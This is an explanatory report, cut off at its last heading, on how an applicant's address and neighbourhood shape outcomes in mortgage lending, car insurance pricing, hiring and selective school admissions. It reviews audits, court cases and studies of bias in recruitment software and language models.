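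Three or four rows of this table could be cited as evidence that lenders treat neighbourhoods unequally, and about as many could be cited as evidence that they don't. The results conflict partly because average default rates are a poor measure of a lender's standards. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 8% and most in another have a risk of 2%, the first group will default about four times as often, even though everyone faced the same cutoff. The marginal outcome test avoids this problem by comparing only people near the cutoff.

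Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had applied to more than one lender by searching for nearly identical applications, and estimated that over 92% of the groups they found came from a single person. If one lender approved and another refused, that person was probably a borderline case. Borderline Black borrowers defaulted more often than borderline white ones. Lenders may have deliberately relaxed their standards to reach more Black borrowers, or their models may underestimate Black applicants' risk. A model that relied on credit score alone would underestimate it, because Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at every score. Lenders may also care about profit, not just default.

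The evidence on equalised odds also comes from people with several applications. Among those who repaid, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Lenders therefore appear to have been slightly lenient with Black applicants at the margin, while rejecting a larger share of Black than white applicants who would have repaid.

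How unequal a place looks also depends on the measure used. In every state, lenders refused Black applicants more often and Black borrowers defaulted more often, and states with a wide gap in refusals tended to have a wide gap in defaults. But among the 40 states with enough data, no state ranked in the top ten or the bottom ten on all six measures. Adjusting for the county of the home reduced the gap in refusals. Elzayn and colleagues warn against treating that smaller gap as the true one, because comparing only people in the same place would hide redlining.

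### The loans that lenders refused

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. In the first section's invented example, 80% of approved borrowers repaid in both Riverside and Hillside, so neither the lender nor an auditor who has only the lender's records can tell that the lender turned away a much larger share of good payers in Riverside than in Hillside.

A new model trained on those records has the same problem. Any low scorers in the data are people whom the lender approved anyway, perhaps because a loan officer saw that they had large savings. They may repay more reliably than the low scorers the lender refused. If so, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to the applicants it refused. Or the records may contain no low scorers from Riverside, so the model's estimates for them have to be based on people elsewhere.

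Data on people who applied to several lenders partly gets around this, because researchers can compare one lender's refusal with how another lender's loan to the same person turned out. But everyone in this unusual sample eventually got a loan, so it leaves out applicants whom every lender refused, who may be the ones a neighbourhood penalty hurts most. A lender could collect better evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cutoff, but it would have to accept extra defaults.

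### Thin credit files

Credit scores are also less precise for people with thin files, meaning short or sparse credit histories. This can lower a group's approval rate even if its members are just as likely to repay. For example, two groups of 100 applicants might each include 50 safe people, with a 95% chance of repaying, and 50 risky people, with a 65% chance. The lender sees only a good or bad rating for each applicant. The rating is right 90% of the time for the first group, whose members have long histories, and 60% of the time for the second, whose members have thin files.

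A good rating then implies a 92% chance of repayment in the first group but only 83% in the second, because more of the people rated good there are risky. A lender that requires 85% approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. The estimates are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a calibration check would not detect a problem. Noise can also favour the second group. If the lender requires only 75%, it approves everyone in that group, where even a bad rating implies 77%, and still refuses half of the first.

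Residents of areas that lenders have long avoided may have had fewer chances to build a credit record, which would make their scores noisier. Simulations of the US mortgage market suggest that making scores as precise for disadvantaged groups as for others would roughly halve the gap in approvals. Bhutta and colleagues leave this problem out of their study. Their 2-point gap is between people with the same score, so it would leave out any harm from that score being less accurate for one of them. They do suggest that better credit-history data could reduce the gap in scores.

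### What a low valuation does

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 for a house and wants to borrow $180,000, or 90% of its value. If the appraiser values the house at $190,000, the loan would be about 95% of the value. To stay at 90%, the buyer can borrow only $171,000 and must find another $9,000 in cash, persuade the seller to accept less, or give up the purchase. A buyer who has passed the automated underwriting system can still lose the loan at this stage.

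García and Garriga report that lenders gave collateral, meaning a problem with the home as security, as the main reason for about 10% of refusals, compared with about 35% for debt relative to income and 29% for credit history. Low valuations therefore cannot explain most refusals, but these figures leave out buyers who made up the shortfall in cash or withdrew. In 2024, 16.6% of Black applicants and 14.6% of white applicants withdrew before a decision, but the records do not include their reasons.

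An appraiser may value a home below what buyers would pay because of who lives nearby. Buyers may also pay less for the home, and then even an accurate valuation will be low. Comparing valuations with agreed sale prices can reveal the first problem but not the second. Past lending policy may have contributed to the lower prices buyers pay. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) cites research that found home prices in 1990 were 4.8% lower in redlined neighbourhoods than in adjacent areas.

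Automated valuation software that learns from sale prices removes the individual appraiser's prejudice but keeps any discount that buyers apply to the neighbourhood. Its estimates may also be less precise where few homes sell or where the homes differ greatly. Overestimates would not make up for underestimates for borrowers, because a valuation that is too low can block a purchase, while one that is too high does not reduce the agreed price.

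### Where lenders look for customers

Refusal rates leave out people who never apply, so they don't show when a lender avoids an area by not advertising or operating there. Maury and colleagues describe lawsuits accusing lenders of failing to provide credit in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, and others accusing them of "reverse redlining", or targeting those neighbourhoods with overpriced loans.

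Which lender people apply to has a large effect on whether they are refused. When García and Garriga compared Black and white applicants with similar incomes, loan amounts and loan types, the gap in refusal rates was 13.9 percentage points. The gap fell to 7.8 points when they compared applicants at the same lender. Much of the gap arises because Black applicants more often apply to lenders that refuse many people of every race. Branches and advertising may steer them to these lenders, but application records cannot show whether this happens. Bhutta and colleagues compare applicants within each lender, so their 2-point estimate excludes the effect of where people apply. They also found no clear evidence that lenders discourage minority customers from applying, although minority borrowers did receive poorer service.

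Lawsuits offer some evidence on individual lenders. Maury and colleagues collected US fair-lending cases from 1991 to 2023, which covered prices and refusals as well as redlining. Before they were sued, these lenders refused Black applicants 3 percentage points more often than their competitors did. After settling, they cut that refusal rate by nearly 4 points, and the change lasted at least four years. Competitors in the same city that had not been sued cut theirs by 1 point. The average gap across the country can therefore be small even when particular lenders have larger ones. Auditors can also search one lender's decisions for regions with unusual refusal rates, as researchers have done for Bank of America.

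### Car insurance

Car insurers set prices with models that predict the cost of claims, and many openly use location. They defend this by saying that some areas have more expensive accidents. To test that defence, researchers need to know both what insurers charged and what they paid out in each area.

For *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* (2017), ProPublica asked every US state for claims data by zip code, and California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. Reporters then compared liability insurance quotes in different places for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, a clean driving record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people and their property.

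Among zip codes with similarly high claims costs, many car insurers charged over 10% more on average in minority areas than elsewhere. This was true of 33 of 34 companies in Illinois, 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. Some charged over 30% more. Repeating the analysis for 44 kinds of driver gave similar results.

In 2015, after a consumer group found that mostly Black neighbourhoods paid 70% more on average, the insurers' trade association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk". ProPublica's comparison is evidence against that claim, but it relies on average payouts by all insurers, and an individual company's customers may be riskier than average. The reporters could check this for one company, Nationwide, whose own figures appeared in a California filing. When they used those figures, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary grew from 14%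 to 21%.

Differences in cover are a weakness that is harder to dismiss. The imaginary teacher bought generous cover, but many real drivers buy the legal minimum, and their insurers pay out less after a serious accident. If minimum policies are more common in minority areas, average payouts there would understate the risk of insuring the teacher. California's figures adjust for this by counting only minimum cover, but the other three states' figures do not. California also had the smallest share of companies with large gaps, but that may be because it regulates insurers more tightly.

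Regulation seems to matter within Illinois. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge one price for injury coverage throughout Chicago. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in risky minority areas in the statewide comparison, but slightly less in the one within Chicago.

In 2022, the British charity Citizens Advice found that drivers in postcodes with many people of colour paid at least £280 a year more for car insurance than those in mostly white postcodes. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes a later test using quotes for 6,000 addresses in England. Prices were 33% higher in the most ethnically diverse areas than in the least diverse. The average quote for a 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta was £1,975 in one part of Sandwell, near Birmingham, and £2,796 in a more diverse area nearby with similar crime and road accident scores. Neither study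 had data on insurers' claims costs.

Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million motor insurance policies from 2019 to early 2024 for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* matched each policy to the ethnic mix of a small area with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Premiums rose with the share of residents from ethnic minorities, but so did insurers' expected claims costs. In Luton, where minorities make up 43% of the population, the difference in premiums was almost £300 before any adjustment. After adjusting for expected claims, the driver's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban, it was £28 on a premium of £627, one of the largest remaining differences in the study.

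The adjustment depends on the insurers' own predictions. If their models overestimated the risk in minority areas, adjusting for those predictions would make an unfair premium look justified. Barakov and colleagues therefore looked at the claims insurers actually paid, which were also generally higher in areas with more minority residents. That supports the insurers' case, although more of the data on actual claims was missing. The study has ethnicity data only for areas, not for policyholders, so it cannot show whether insurers charge two people of different ethnicities on the same street different premiums.

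The British result looks more favourable to insurers than ProPublica's, but the two don't directly contradict each other. They cover different countries and years, and the FCA study averages over many companies, while ProPublica examined each one separately. The FCA concludes that differences in risk overwhelmingly explain the differences in price, and that lowering premiums in these areas will depend on lowering the cost of claims. Until claims costs fall, a careful driver in Luton will keep paying more than an equally careful driver in a place where other people have fewer accidents.

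## Does an applicant's address affect hiring?

An employer can tell from an address how far an applicant would have to travel and what kind of neighbourhood they live in. Poor neighbourhoods are often a long way from jobs, so an employer who turns down applicants from one may be reacting to the journey, the neighbourhood or both. Researchers can separate the two effects with a correspondence experiment, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ only in chosen details and count the replies.

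### Commutes and neighbourhoods in Washington

For *Do Low-Wage Employers Discriminate against Applicants with Long Commutes?*, Phillips (2020) sent 2,260 fictitious résumés to 565 vacancies in Washington, DC, for jobs that needed only a high school education. Each employer received four résumés, two with addresses about 3 miles from the job in a straight line and two with addresses 5 to 6 miles away. In each pair, one address was in an affluent area and the other in a poor area, where median income was $74,000 lower. Phillips counted any positive reply, such as a request for an interview, as a callback.

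| Callback rate | Near the job | Far from the job |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent area | 20.7% | 17.7% |
| Poor area | 19.5% | 17.0% |

Across both kinds of area, applicants with far addresses received 14% fewer callbacks, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. Each extra mile lowered the callback rate by about 1.1 points. Employers called back applicants with stereotypically Black names 6 points less often than others, about the same reduction as for living five to six miles further from the job.

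The estimate is not very precise. By chance, more of the résumés with distant addresses had Black names, and adjusting for this and other details reduced the gap to 2.4 points, just short of statistical significance. But a second comparison supports the finding. An address in the middle of the city is near some jobs and far from others, so Phillips could compare how employers treated the same address at different distances, which rules out fixed features of the neighbourhood as an explanation. The penalty for distance in this comparison was 7.4 points, with a wide margin of error.

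Among applicants who lived equally far from the job, the callback rate was 1 percentage point lower for those from poor areas than for those from affluent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more, so it could have missed a real penalty of 1 or 2 points. An earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago found that employers preferred applicants from richer neighbourhoods, but it did not account for distance. Phillips calculates that in Washington, distance would explain about two-thirds of such a preference.

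European evidence also suggests that a neighbourhood's reputation matters little by itself. In a British experiment by Tunstall and colleagues (2013), which Phillips summarises, employers called back applicants from poor neighbourhoods about as often as applicants from "bland" ones at similar distances from the job. A French study of accounting jobs found no effect of the applicant's home town either, although accountants face a very different market from people seeking low-wage work.

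These results may help explain why adults in the Moving to Opportunity experiment earned no more after leaving poor neighbourhoods. The vouchers gave them better-off neighbours but did not necessarily bring them closer to work. If employers care mainly about an applicant's commute, a faster bus route could help the applicant more than moving to a richer area nearby.

### Race and the location of jobs

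A penalty for distance widens racial gaps only where Black workers live further from jobs than white workers do. In Washington, the average Black resident lives 0.9 miles further from low-wage jobs than the average white resident. Phillips estimates that this extra distance lowers Black applicants' callback rate by about 1 percentage point, a sixth of the penalty for a Black name. But Card, Rothstein and Yi (2024), in *Re‐assessing the Spatial Mismatch Hypothesis*, found that in most large US cities Black workers live closer to jobs than white workers. In those cities, a preference for nearby applicants could favour Black applicants on average and still exclude residents of a few remote districts. Their study compares people who have jobs, however, so it is weaker evidence about those whom distance has kept out of work.

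The employer's neighbourhood also matters. Agan and Starr (2024), in *Employers' Neighborhoods and Racial Discrimination*, sent over 15,000 applications from matched pairs of fictitious Black and white job seekers to businesses in New Jersey and New York City. Employers in whiter neighbourhoods favoured white applicants much more heavily, even after adjusting for many other differences. The researchers could assign names at random but not business locations, so unmeasured differences between the firms may contribute to this pattern. In simulations, Agan and Starr found that when jobs are far from Black neighbourhoods, Black applicants have fewer openings nearby and face more discrimination when they apply elsewhere.

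Employers in less Black neighbourhoods also appeared much more likely to assume that a Black applicant had a criminal record when they had no information about records. Phillips warns that hiding addresses could have a similar effect, because employers who can no longer see how far an applicant would commute may guess from the applicant's race.

### Lateness, absence and turnover

Employers may plausibly prefer applicants who live nearby because they are likely to miss less work. Many low-wage workers in Washington travel by bus, which is slow and unpredictable. The trip downtown took 32 minutes from the most common near address in a poor area and 77 minutes, with a change of bus, from the most common far one. Phillips cites German research implying that eliminating a 9-mile commute would reduce absences by 15 to 20%. The nearer applicants in his experiment lived 2.6 miles closer on average,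 so he expects them to have 5 to 6% fewer absences.

That is a small benefit. If a distant worker missed ten days a year, a nearby one would miss about nine and a half. A 14% cut in callbacks seems large for a difference of half a day. Employers may worry more about lateness and resignations, but the experiment can't measure either because the applicants were fictitious.

The distance penalty was about the same for applicants from affluent areas (3.0 points) as for those from poor areas (2.5 points). This suggests the penalty also doesn't come from employers wondering why someone has to look for work so far from home, since that suspicion should be strongest towards applicants from affluent areas with plenty of jobs. Distance is a crude guide to reliability because it doesn't account for whether the applicant has a car or plans to move. An employer could instead state the shift times and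 ask applicants whether they can get to work on time.

### How software applies the same preference

Recruitment software can turn a preference for nearby applicants into a fixed rule. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) examines a matching tool used by an unnamed recruitment firm. The tool extracts features such as job titles from CVs and scores how similar they are in meaning to the vacancy's requirements. It combines this with a score from fixed rules, then adjusts the total according to how far the candidate lives from the employer. Recruiters receive a ranked list of the top candidates.

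If the tool multiplies a distant candidate's score by 0.8, a score of 85 becomes 68, and a nearby candidate with 70 moves ahead. The firm's recruiters see the ranking without the scores, so they would not know that the distant candidate was the better match.

To prevent other kinds of bias, the firm's tool removes gendered language and ignores employment dates and the names of past employers and universities. Brännström and colleagues found only one way the tool itself could still discriminate, a deliberate adjustment for distance that favours candidates in cities and industrial regions over those in less populated areas. They advised the firm to remove the adjustment, tailor it to the job and location, or test its effects. Their analysis relies on interviews with two recruiters and a developer and includes no data on hiring outcomes, so it documents a real commute penalty in the software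 but not how many people lose jobs because of it.

Employers in Washington still called back more than 17% of distant applicants. A filter that hid everyone living more than five miles away would have been harsher, because it would have excluded most distant applicants entirely. It would also exclude many ordinary applications, since disadvantaged job seekers in one sample from the city applied for jobs an average of 5.3 miles away.

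A model trained on an employer's records to predict which recruits will stay can also learn to penalise applicants who live far away. Suppose 80% of nearby recruits and 70% of distant ones stay for at least a year. If distance is the only useful information the model has, and the employer interviews only people with a predicted chance of staying above 75%, the employer will reject every distant applicant, although most would have stayed. The employer may have caused the difference by starting shifts before the first bus arrives.

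The records can also make distant applicants look more reliable than they are if managers hired only the strongest of them. Like a lender's records, these records don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

A retention model that uses an applicant's distance from work treats the applicant differently for each job, since someone who lives far from one workplace may live close to another. If the model uses postcodes instead, living in a low-scoring postcode lowers an applicant's score for every vacancy. For example, if a retailer trains a model on the postcodes of staff at its city-centre shops and then uses it for a new suburban branch, the model may mark down people who live next door to the branch. A postcode can also act as a proxy for race, and Illinois law restricts its use in AI hiring for that reason. There is little public evidence on how many employers use retention models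 that include distance or postcode.

Advertising can exclude people before they apply. As with mortgages, if an employer advertised a vacancy only in selected postcodes, its records of applicants would not show this. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that if a system shows job advertisements only to men, women may not realise that they are missing out. Residents of an excluded district may not realise it either. The review's examples concern traits other than address. In one experiment, Google showed simulated men more advertisements for a coaching agency promising high salaries.

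Advertising a job locally can be reasonable, since a café has little to gain from paying to reach people 30 miles away. Showing the ad to everyone within a set radius of the workplace at least roughly reflects how far applicants would have to travel. A hand-picked list of postcodes is harder to defend if it leaves out a poor district that is closer to the job than some districts on the list.

### How language models judge a neighbourhood's name

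Employers can also use a large language model to read applications. Its training text includes descriptions of places and the people who live there, so an address can affect its output even without a distance formula or staff records.

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 Chicago neighbourhoods and 109 in Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They identified each neighbourhood by name, coordinates, or both. In Chicago, six of the models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at most 0.13 points. With names, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose ratings varied by 0.67 points on coordinates alone.

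The names carried some accurate information, since all seven models tended to give lower ratings to Chicago neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime. They also gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Black residents, but in Chicago the share of Black residents and the crime rate are so closely correlated that Nguyen and Lin could not separate their effects.

The test was clearer in Los Angeles, where all seven models rated neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents as less safe, even after adjusting for crime and household income. GPT-4o-mini's ratings would differ by an estimated 1.14 points between two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. Nguyen and Lin also compared 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but possibly different incomes, and found an average gap of 0.18 to 2.30 points, depending on the model.

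Recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol, so adjusting for it is imperfect. But the models' ratings followed homicide, which is nearly always reported, more closely than they followed offences that officers find by looking for them.

Two further tests on GPT-4o-mini suggest that it was reacting to the neighbourhood's name itself. The ratings hardly changed when the prompt placed Chicago's neighbourhood names in Los Angeles, or the other way round. The penalty for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles remained when the prompt stated how a neighbourhood ranked for violent crime.

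Nguyen and Lin argue that hiding the place name doesn't solve the problem, because it removes accurate information about crime along with the bias. That tradeoff matters to someone deciding where to walk at night, but a recruiter doesn't need to know how safe an applicant's street is. If the commute matters, the employer can calculate the travel time separately and give the model only that.

### Racial steering in housing search

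*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models link people to places by race. It looked for steering, or directing home seekers to different areas because of a trait such as race. Seven models recommended five zip codes at a time in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompts gave the user's race as Black, Hispanic or white, or left it unstated. Some prompts added a preference, such as a family home or a limited budget, and some also asked the model to infer the user's priorities. The tests produced 20,160 data points.

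Some models steered users towards areas with more residents of their own race even when the prompt contained no preferences. More models usually did so when the prompt included preferences. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black users who wanted a family home to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, which often scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They mostly recommended the more prosperous North Side to other users with the same preferences.

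The pattern varied by city. In Houston, stating preferences reversed the steering of Black users towards Black areas. Asking the models to infer priorities as well eliminated that steering there, but the models then steered Black and Hispanic users towards whiter zip codes. Prompts that specified a budget and a commute produced little steering outside Houston, perhaps because they left the models less to interpret. Samad and colleagues tested models that have since been replaced, and their prompts stated the user's race, which real users may not do.

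### Evidence from AI screening

A model that rates a neighbourhood as dangerous may still ignore it when reading a résumé, so these tests do not show whether an address affects hiring. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a questionnaire designed to measure racism in people. The scores did not predict how unequally the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. If anything, models with less racist answers tended to make more unequal recommendations. Researchers therefore need to test hiring decisions directly.

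The closest direct evidence comes from China and concerns applicants' region of origin, not their address. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to choose between two candidates who were identical except for their region. They compared every pair of China's 34 provincial-level regions, in both orders, in nine tasks, three of which concerned jobs. In each job task, the most favoured region's win rate was at least 79 percentage points higher than the least favoured region's. Regions with larger economies tended to win. The models also ranked the regions similarly for jobs (average rank correlation 0.85), so an applicant rejected by one model might do no better with an employer using another.

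Making the models choose between two otherwise identical applicants probably exaggerates the effect on real hiring, because even a very slight preference, applied consistently, could make one region win every time. An employer that scores applicants separately might see almost no difference. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models could still infer ethnicity from résumés without names or other identity fields, but when they scored suitability out of 100, any consistent difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points. By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared résumés in pairs and found clear differences between ethnic groups in four models, even when the résumés differed only in the languages listed.

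There is almost no evidence on whether a home address itself affects hiring. Résumé audits have mostly tested other clues to identity. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) varied names, pronouns, affiliations and languages, and its sample résumé lists a past employer's location only as the placeholder "City, State". *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a study that changed names associated with Indian regions, castes and genders in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Names can suggest where a family comes from, but not the length of an applicant's commute.

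Research on names also shows how quickly such findings can go out of date. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) analysed over 2 million emails that models had written to job applicants and found that the models tended to favour white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

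Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from developers' work to align models after initial training, although they tested only one model from 2023. That work may not have changed how models treat addresses, since developers have had more reason to test for bias by name. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that treats names evenly will also treat neighbourhoods evenly, or that a result for one version will hold for the next.

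Phillips's experiment would be easy to repeat on a language model, by giving it the same résumé with addresses near the job and far from it, in rich and poor areas. The results might be the opposite of those from human employers. Most of the models that Nguyen and Lin tested responded strongly to neighbourhood names and barely to coordinates, so a model might penalise an applicant for living in a stigmatised area and give no weight to how close they live to the job.

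## How does place decide who gets into a school?

Popular state schools often have more applicants than places, and many use applicants' addresses to decide whom to admit. A catchment rule gives priority to children who live inside a boundary, and is the usual rule for lycées, France's upper secondary schools. Outside Paris, pupils starting a general or technological course go to the lycée for their sector unless they obtain an exemption, according to Académie de Paris (2026), the capital's education authority. Under a distance tie-break, common in England, an oversubscribed school admits the applicants who live nearest. Some selective systems use a formula that gives weight to an applicant's neighbourhood or previous school.

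Catchments and distance rules make families pay for school places through house prices. Suppose two identical houses stand on opposite sides of a catchment boundary, and parents will pay £30,000 more for the one inside. A buyer with a 10% deposit needs another £3,000 in cash and has to borrow another £27,000. A family that can't save the cash, or that a lender turns down, loses the school along with the house. Tenants pay through higher rents. The premium stops abruptly at a catchment boundary, unless the authority blurs the boundary, but under a distance rule it shrinks gradually as the chance of admission falls. The distance cutoff also moves. If a school admitted children from up to 0.9 miles away last year and more families then move in nearby, this year's cutoff may be 0.7 miles, and a family that paid extra to live 0.8 miles away won't get a place.

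If an admission formula favours poor areas, a well-off family can improve its child's chances by moving to one, which may push up rents for the people the formula was meant to help. If the formula instead favours pupils from disadvantaged schools, the family only has to get its child into one of those schools, though that may also depend on its address.

### England's 2020 A-level grades

English universities select mainly on A-levels, the exams that pupils take at 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a replacement. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explains the method. Teachers gave each pupil the grade they thought most likely in each subject and ranked the pupils within each grade. A statistical model then predicted how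 many of each grade the school would have obtained, using its past results in the subject and adjusting for how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams compared with previous pupils. The exam boards assigned the predicted grades to pupils in rank order.

Ofqual had good reason not to rely on teachers' grades alone. They would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers were also more optimistic at some schools than at others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual therefore gave a school's history more weight than its teachers' grades. It also ignored any trend of improvement in a school's results.

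Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where 10% usually get a B, 30% a C, 40% a D and 20% an E. The model allots two Bs, six Cs, eight Ds and four Es. The best pupil, whom her teachers expect to get an A*, gets a B because nobody at the school has recently done better. At another school, 20% usually get an A* and 30% an A, so the pupil ranked tenth out of 20 gets an A. The adjustment for earlier exam results hardly helps the pupil at the first school, because it depends on the whole class. If her own record raised the predicted share of A grades by two percentage points, that would add only 0.4 of an A grade across the 20 pupils.

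When a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for very small groups. For example, if 10% of a school's pupils usually get an A, the expected number in a class of four is 0.4. There is a 34% chance that at least one of the four would get an A, in which case a model that awards none is wrong.

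Because teachers' grades were generous, this exemption helped pupils in small classes, which are more common at fee-paying schools. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at fee-paying schools, 2 points at comprehensives (non-selective state schools) and 2.4 points nationally. The model lowered nearly 40% of teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. About one in 28 final grades differed from the teacher's by two or more grades.

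Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or socioeconomic group, but its analysis compared group averages, which can look normal even if the model grades the strongest pupils at weak schools too low. In tests on 2019 data, the model placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. That is a loose standard when a university place can depend on a single grade. Emails written before the results and published by Schools Week (*John Dickens*, 2021) warned that pupils would be judged on their schools' past attainment and that improving schools would be penalised.

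Pupils protested when they received their grades on 13 August, and four days later Ofqual and the government abandoned the model. Each pupil then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This helped the chemistry pupil in the example, but it did less for pupils with cautious teachers, who now had to compete with pupils whose teachers had been generous.

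### Chicago's census-tract tiers

Chicago uses neighbourhood data to open its selective high schools to children from poorer areas. According to Chicago Public Schools' *GoCPS Tier Process*, the city scores each census tract on five social and economic measures, including adults' education, and on achievement at nearby elementary schools. It then ranks the tracts and divides them into four tiers with roughly equal numbers of school-age children.

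About 30% of places go to the highest scorers in the city, and the tiers share the rest equally. A school with 200 places would fill 60 by score alone and 35 from each tier. The citywide share used to be 40%, but the city cut it after local opposition, according to Education Week (2019).

All families in a tract share its tier, so a wealthy family in a poor tract benefits, as Chicago Helper's *CPS Tier Lookup*, an unofficial guide, points out. A poor family in a rich tract has to compete with its wealthier neighbours. The city updates the tiers as new census data arrive. If enough well-off families move into a poor tract, it may rise a tier, and its original residents will then face stronger competition.

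According to *Selective Success*, a report by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, almost 70% of pupils at the selective schools are Black or Hispanic, but those groups form a majority at only three of the eight highest-ranked schools. These figures don't measure the effect of the tiers, because they include no estimate of whom the schools would have admitted on scores alone. New York City's eight specialised high schools offer a rough comparison, because they select mainly on one test, without tiers. Only 3.5% of the pupils they admitted in 2026 were Black and 6.5% were Hispanic (Sundaram, 2026, *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools*).

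### Boston's exam schools

Boston has changed its exam school admission rules several times, so its intake under different rules can be compared. Until the pandemic, its three exam schools ranked applicants from the whole city on grades and a test. For 2021–22 the city dropped the test, offered 20% of places to those with the best grades and divided the rest between zip codes according to their number of school-age children. The Dorchester Reporter's *New data drive review of city exam school admissions* describes the system that followed, in which the city sorted census tracts into eight socioeconomic tiers and applicants competed within their own tier. Applicants who attended a high-poverty school or lived in public housing could receive bonus points. The city introduced a new entrance test starting with applicants for 2023–24.

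Black pupils received 13% of seventh-grade invitations in 2020–21 and 24% in 2022–23, but only 15% in 2025–26, according to Dorchester Reporter's *Policy, history on exam schools put BPS at risk vs. US priorities*. The white share fell from 40% to 24% in 2023–24, then rose to 32%. Over the whole period, the Latino share rose from 21% to 26%, while the Asian share hardly changed. Most of the early gain for Black pupils disappeared while the tiers were still in use. The return of the test may be one reason, but these figures don't separate its effect from changes in who applied.

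A child could also face different competition without moving, because a tract's tier could change. Boston Public Schools reported that 94 of the city's 206 tracts changed tier for 2024–25. The city merged the eight tiers into four for the following year, partly to reduce such changes, according to its *Exam Schools Tier Map*.

The bonus points could also shut out pupils with perfect marks. Suppose grades and the test are worth at most 100 points and attending a high-poverty school adds 10. If applicants scoring above 100 fill all the places in a tier, a pupil with perfect marks from a school without the bonus cannot get in. Boston's superintendent acknowledged that where a qualified pupil lived could make admission "sometimes mathematically impossible", according to WBUR's *Boston School Committee approves changes to exam school admissions* (2025).

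In November 2025 the city abolished the school bonus. It now offers 20% of places to the top applicants citywide and the other 80% within the four tiers. In the district's simulations of these rules, Black pupils received 15% of invitations and white pupils 33%. These shares are almost the same as those for 2025–26, though WBUR presents the figure for Black pupils as a fall from 20%. Committee member Stephen Alkins voted against the change because many of the district's most marginalised pupils had long been shut out of these schools.

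White and Asian families have objected to both the zip-code plan and the tiers. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. Boston School Committee* (2025), a complaint on behalf of families including some whose children were refused places, argues that the tiers are a proxy for race and put the group above the individual. A federal appeals court had already upheld the zip-code plan, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2024. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the case against the tiers, according to GBH's *Parents group pledges to fight on after judge dismisses lawsuit* (2026). The families appealed, and in August groups representing Black, Latino and Asian families filed a brief defending the policy, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *US Court of Appeals Brief for Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence* (2026).

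White and Asian pupils are overrepresented relative to the city's school-age population, which is the comparison the judge used. Together they received 52% of invitations in 2025–26, although more than two-thirds of the city's school-age children are Black or Latino. Their share has fallen from 61% in 2020–21.

Selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, hold an admission lottery, and pupils from more affluent schools need a higher test score to enter it. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that lower courts rejected a challenge because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to decide whether challengers must show that kind of group harm, and its ruling may settle which comparison courts should use. A lawyer at the Pacific Legal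 Foundation told Sundaram that harm to a single student should be enough to bring a case. Supporters of admissions reform fear that a ruling to that effect would deter districts from changing their rules.

### The Paris Affelnet reform

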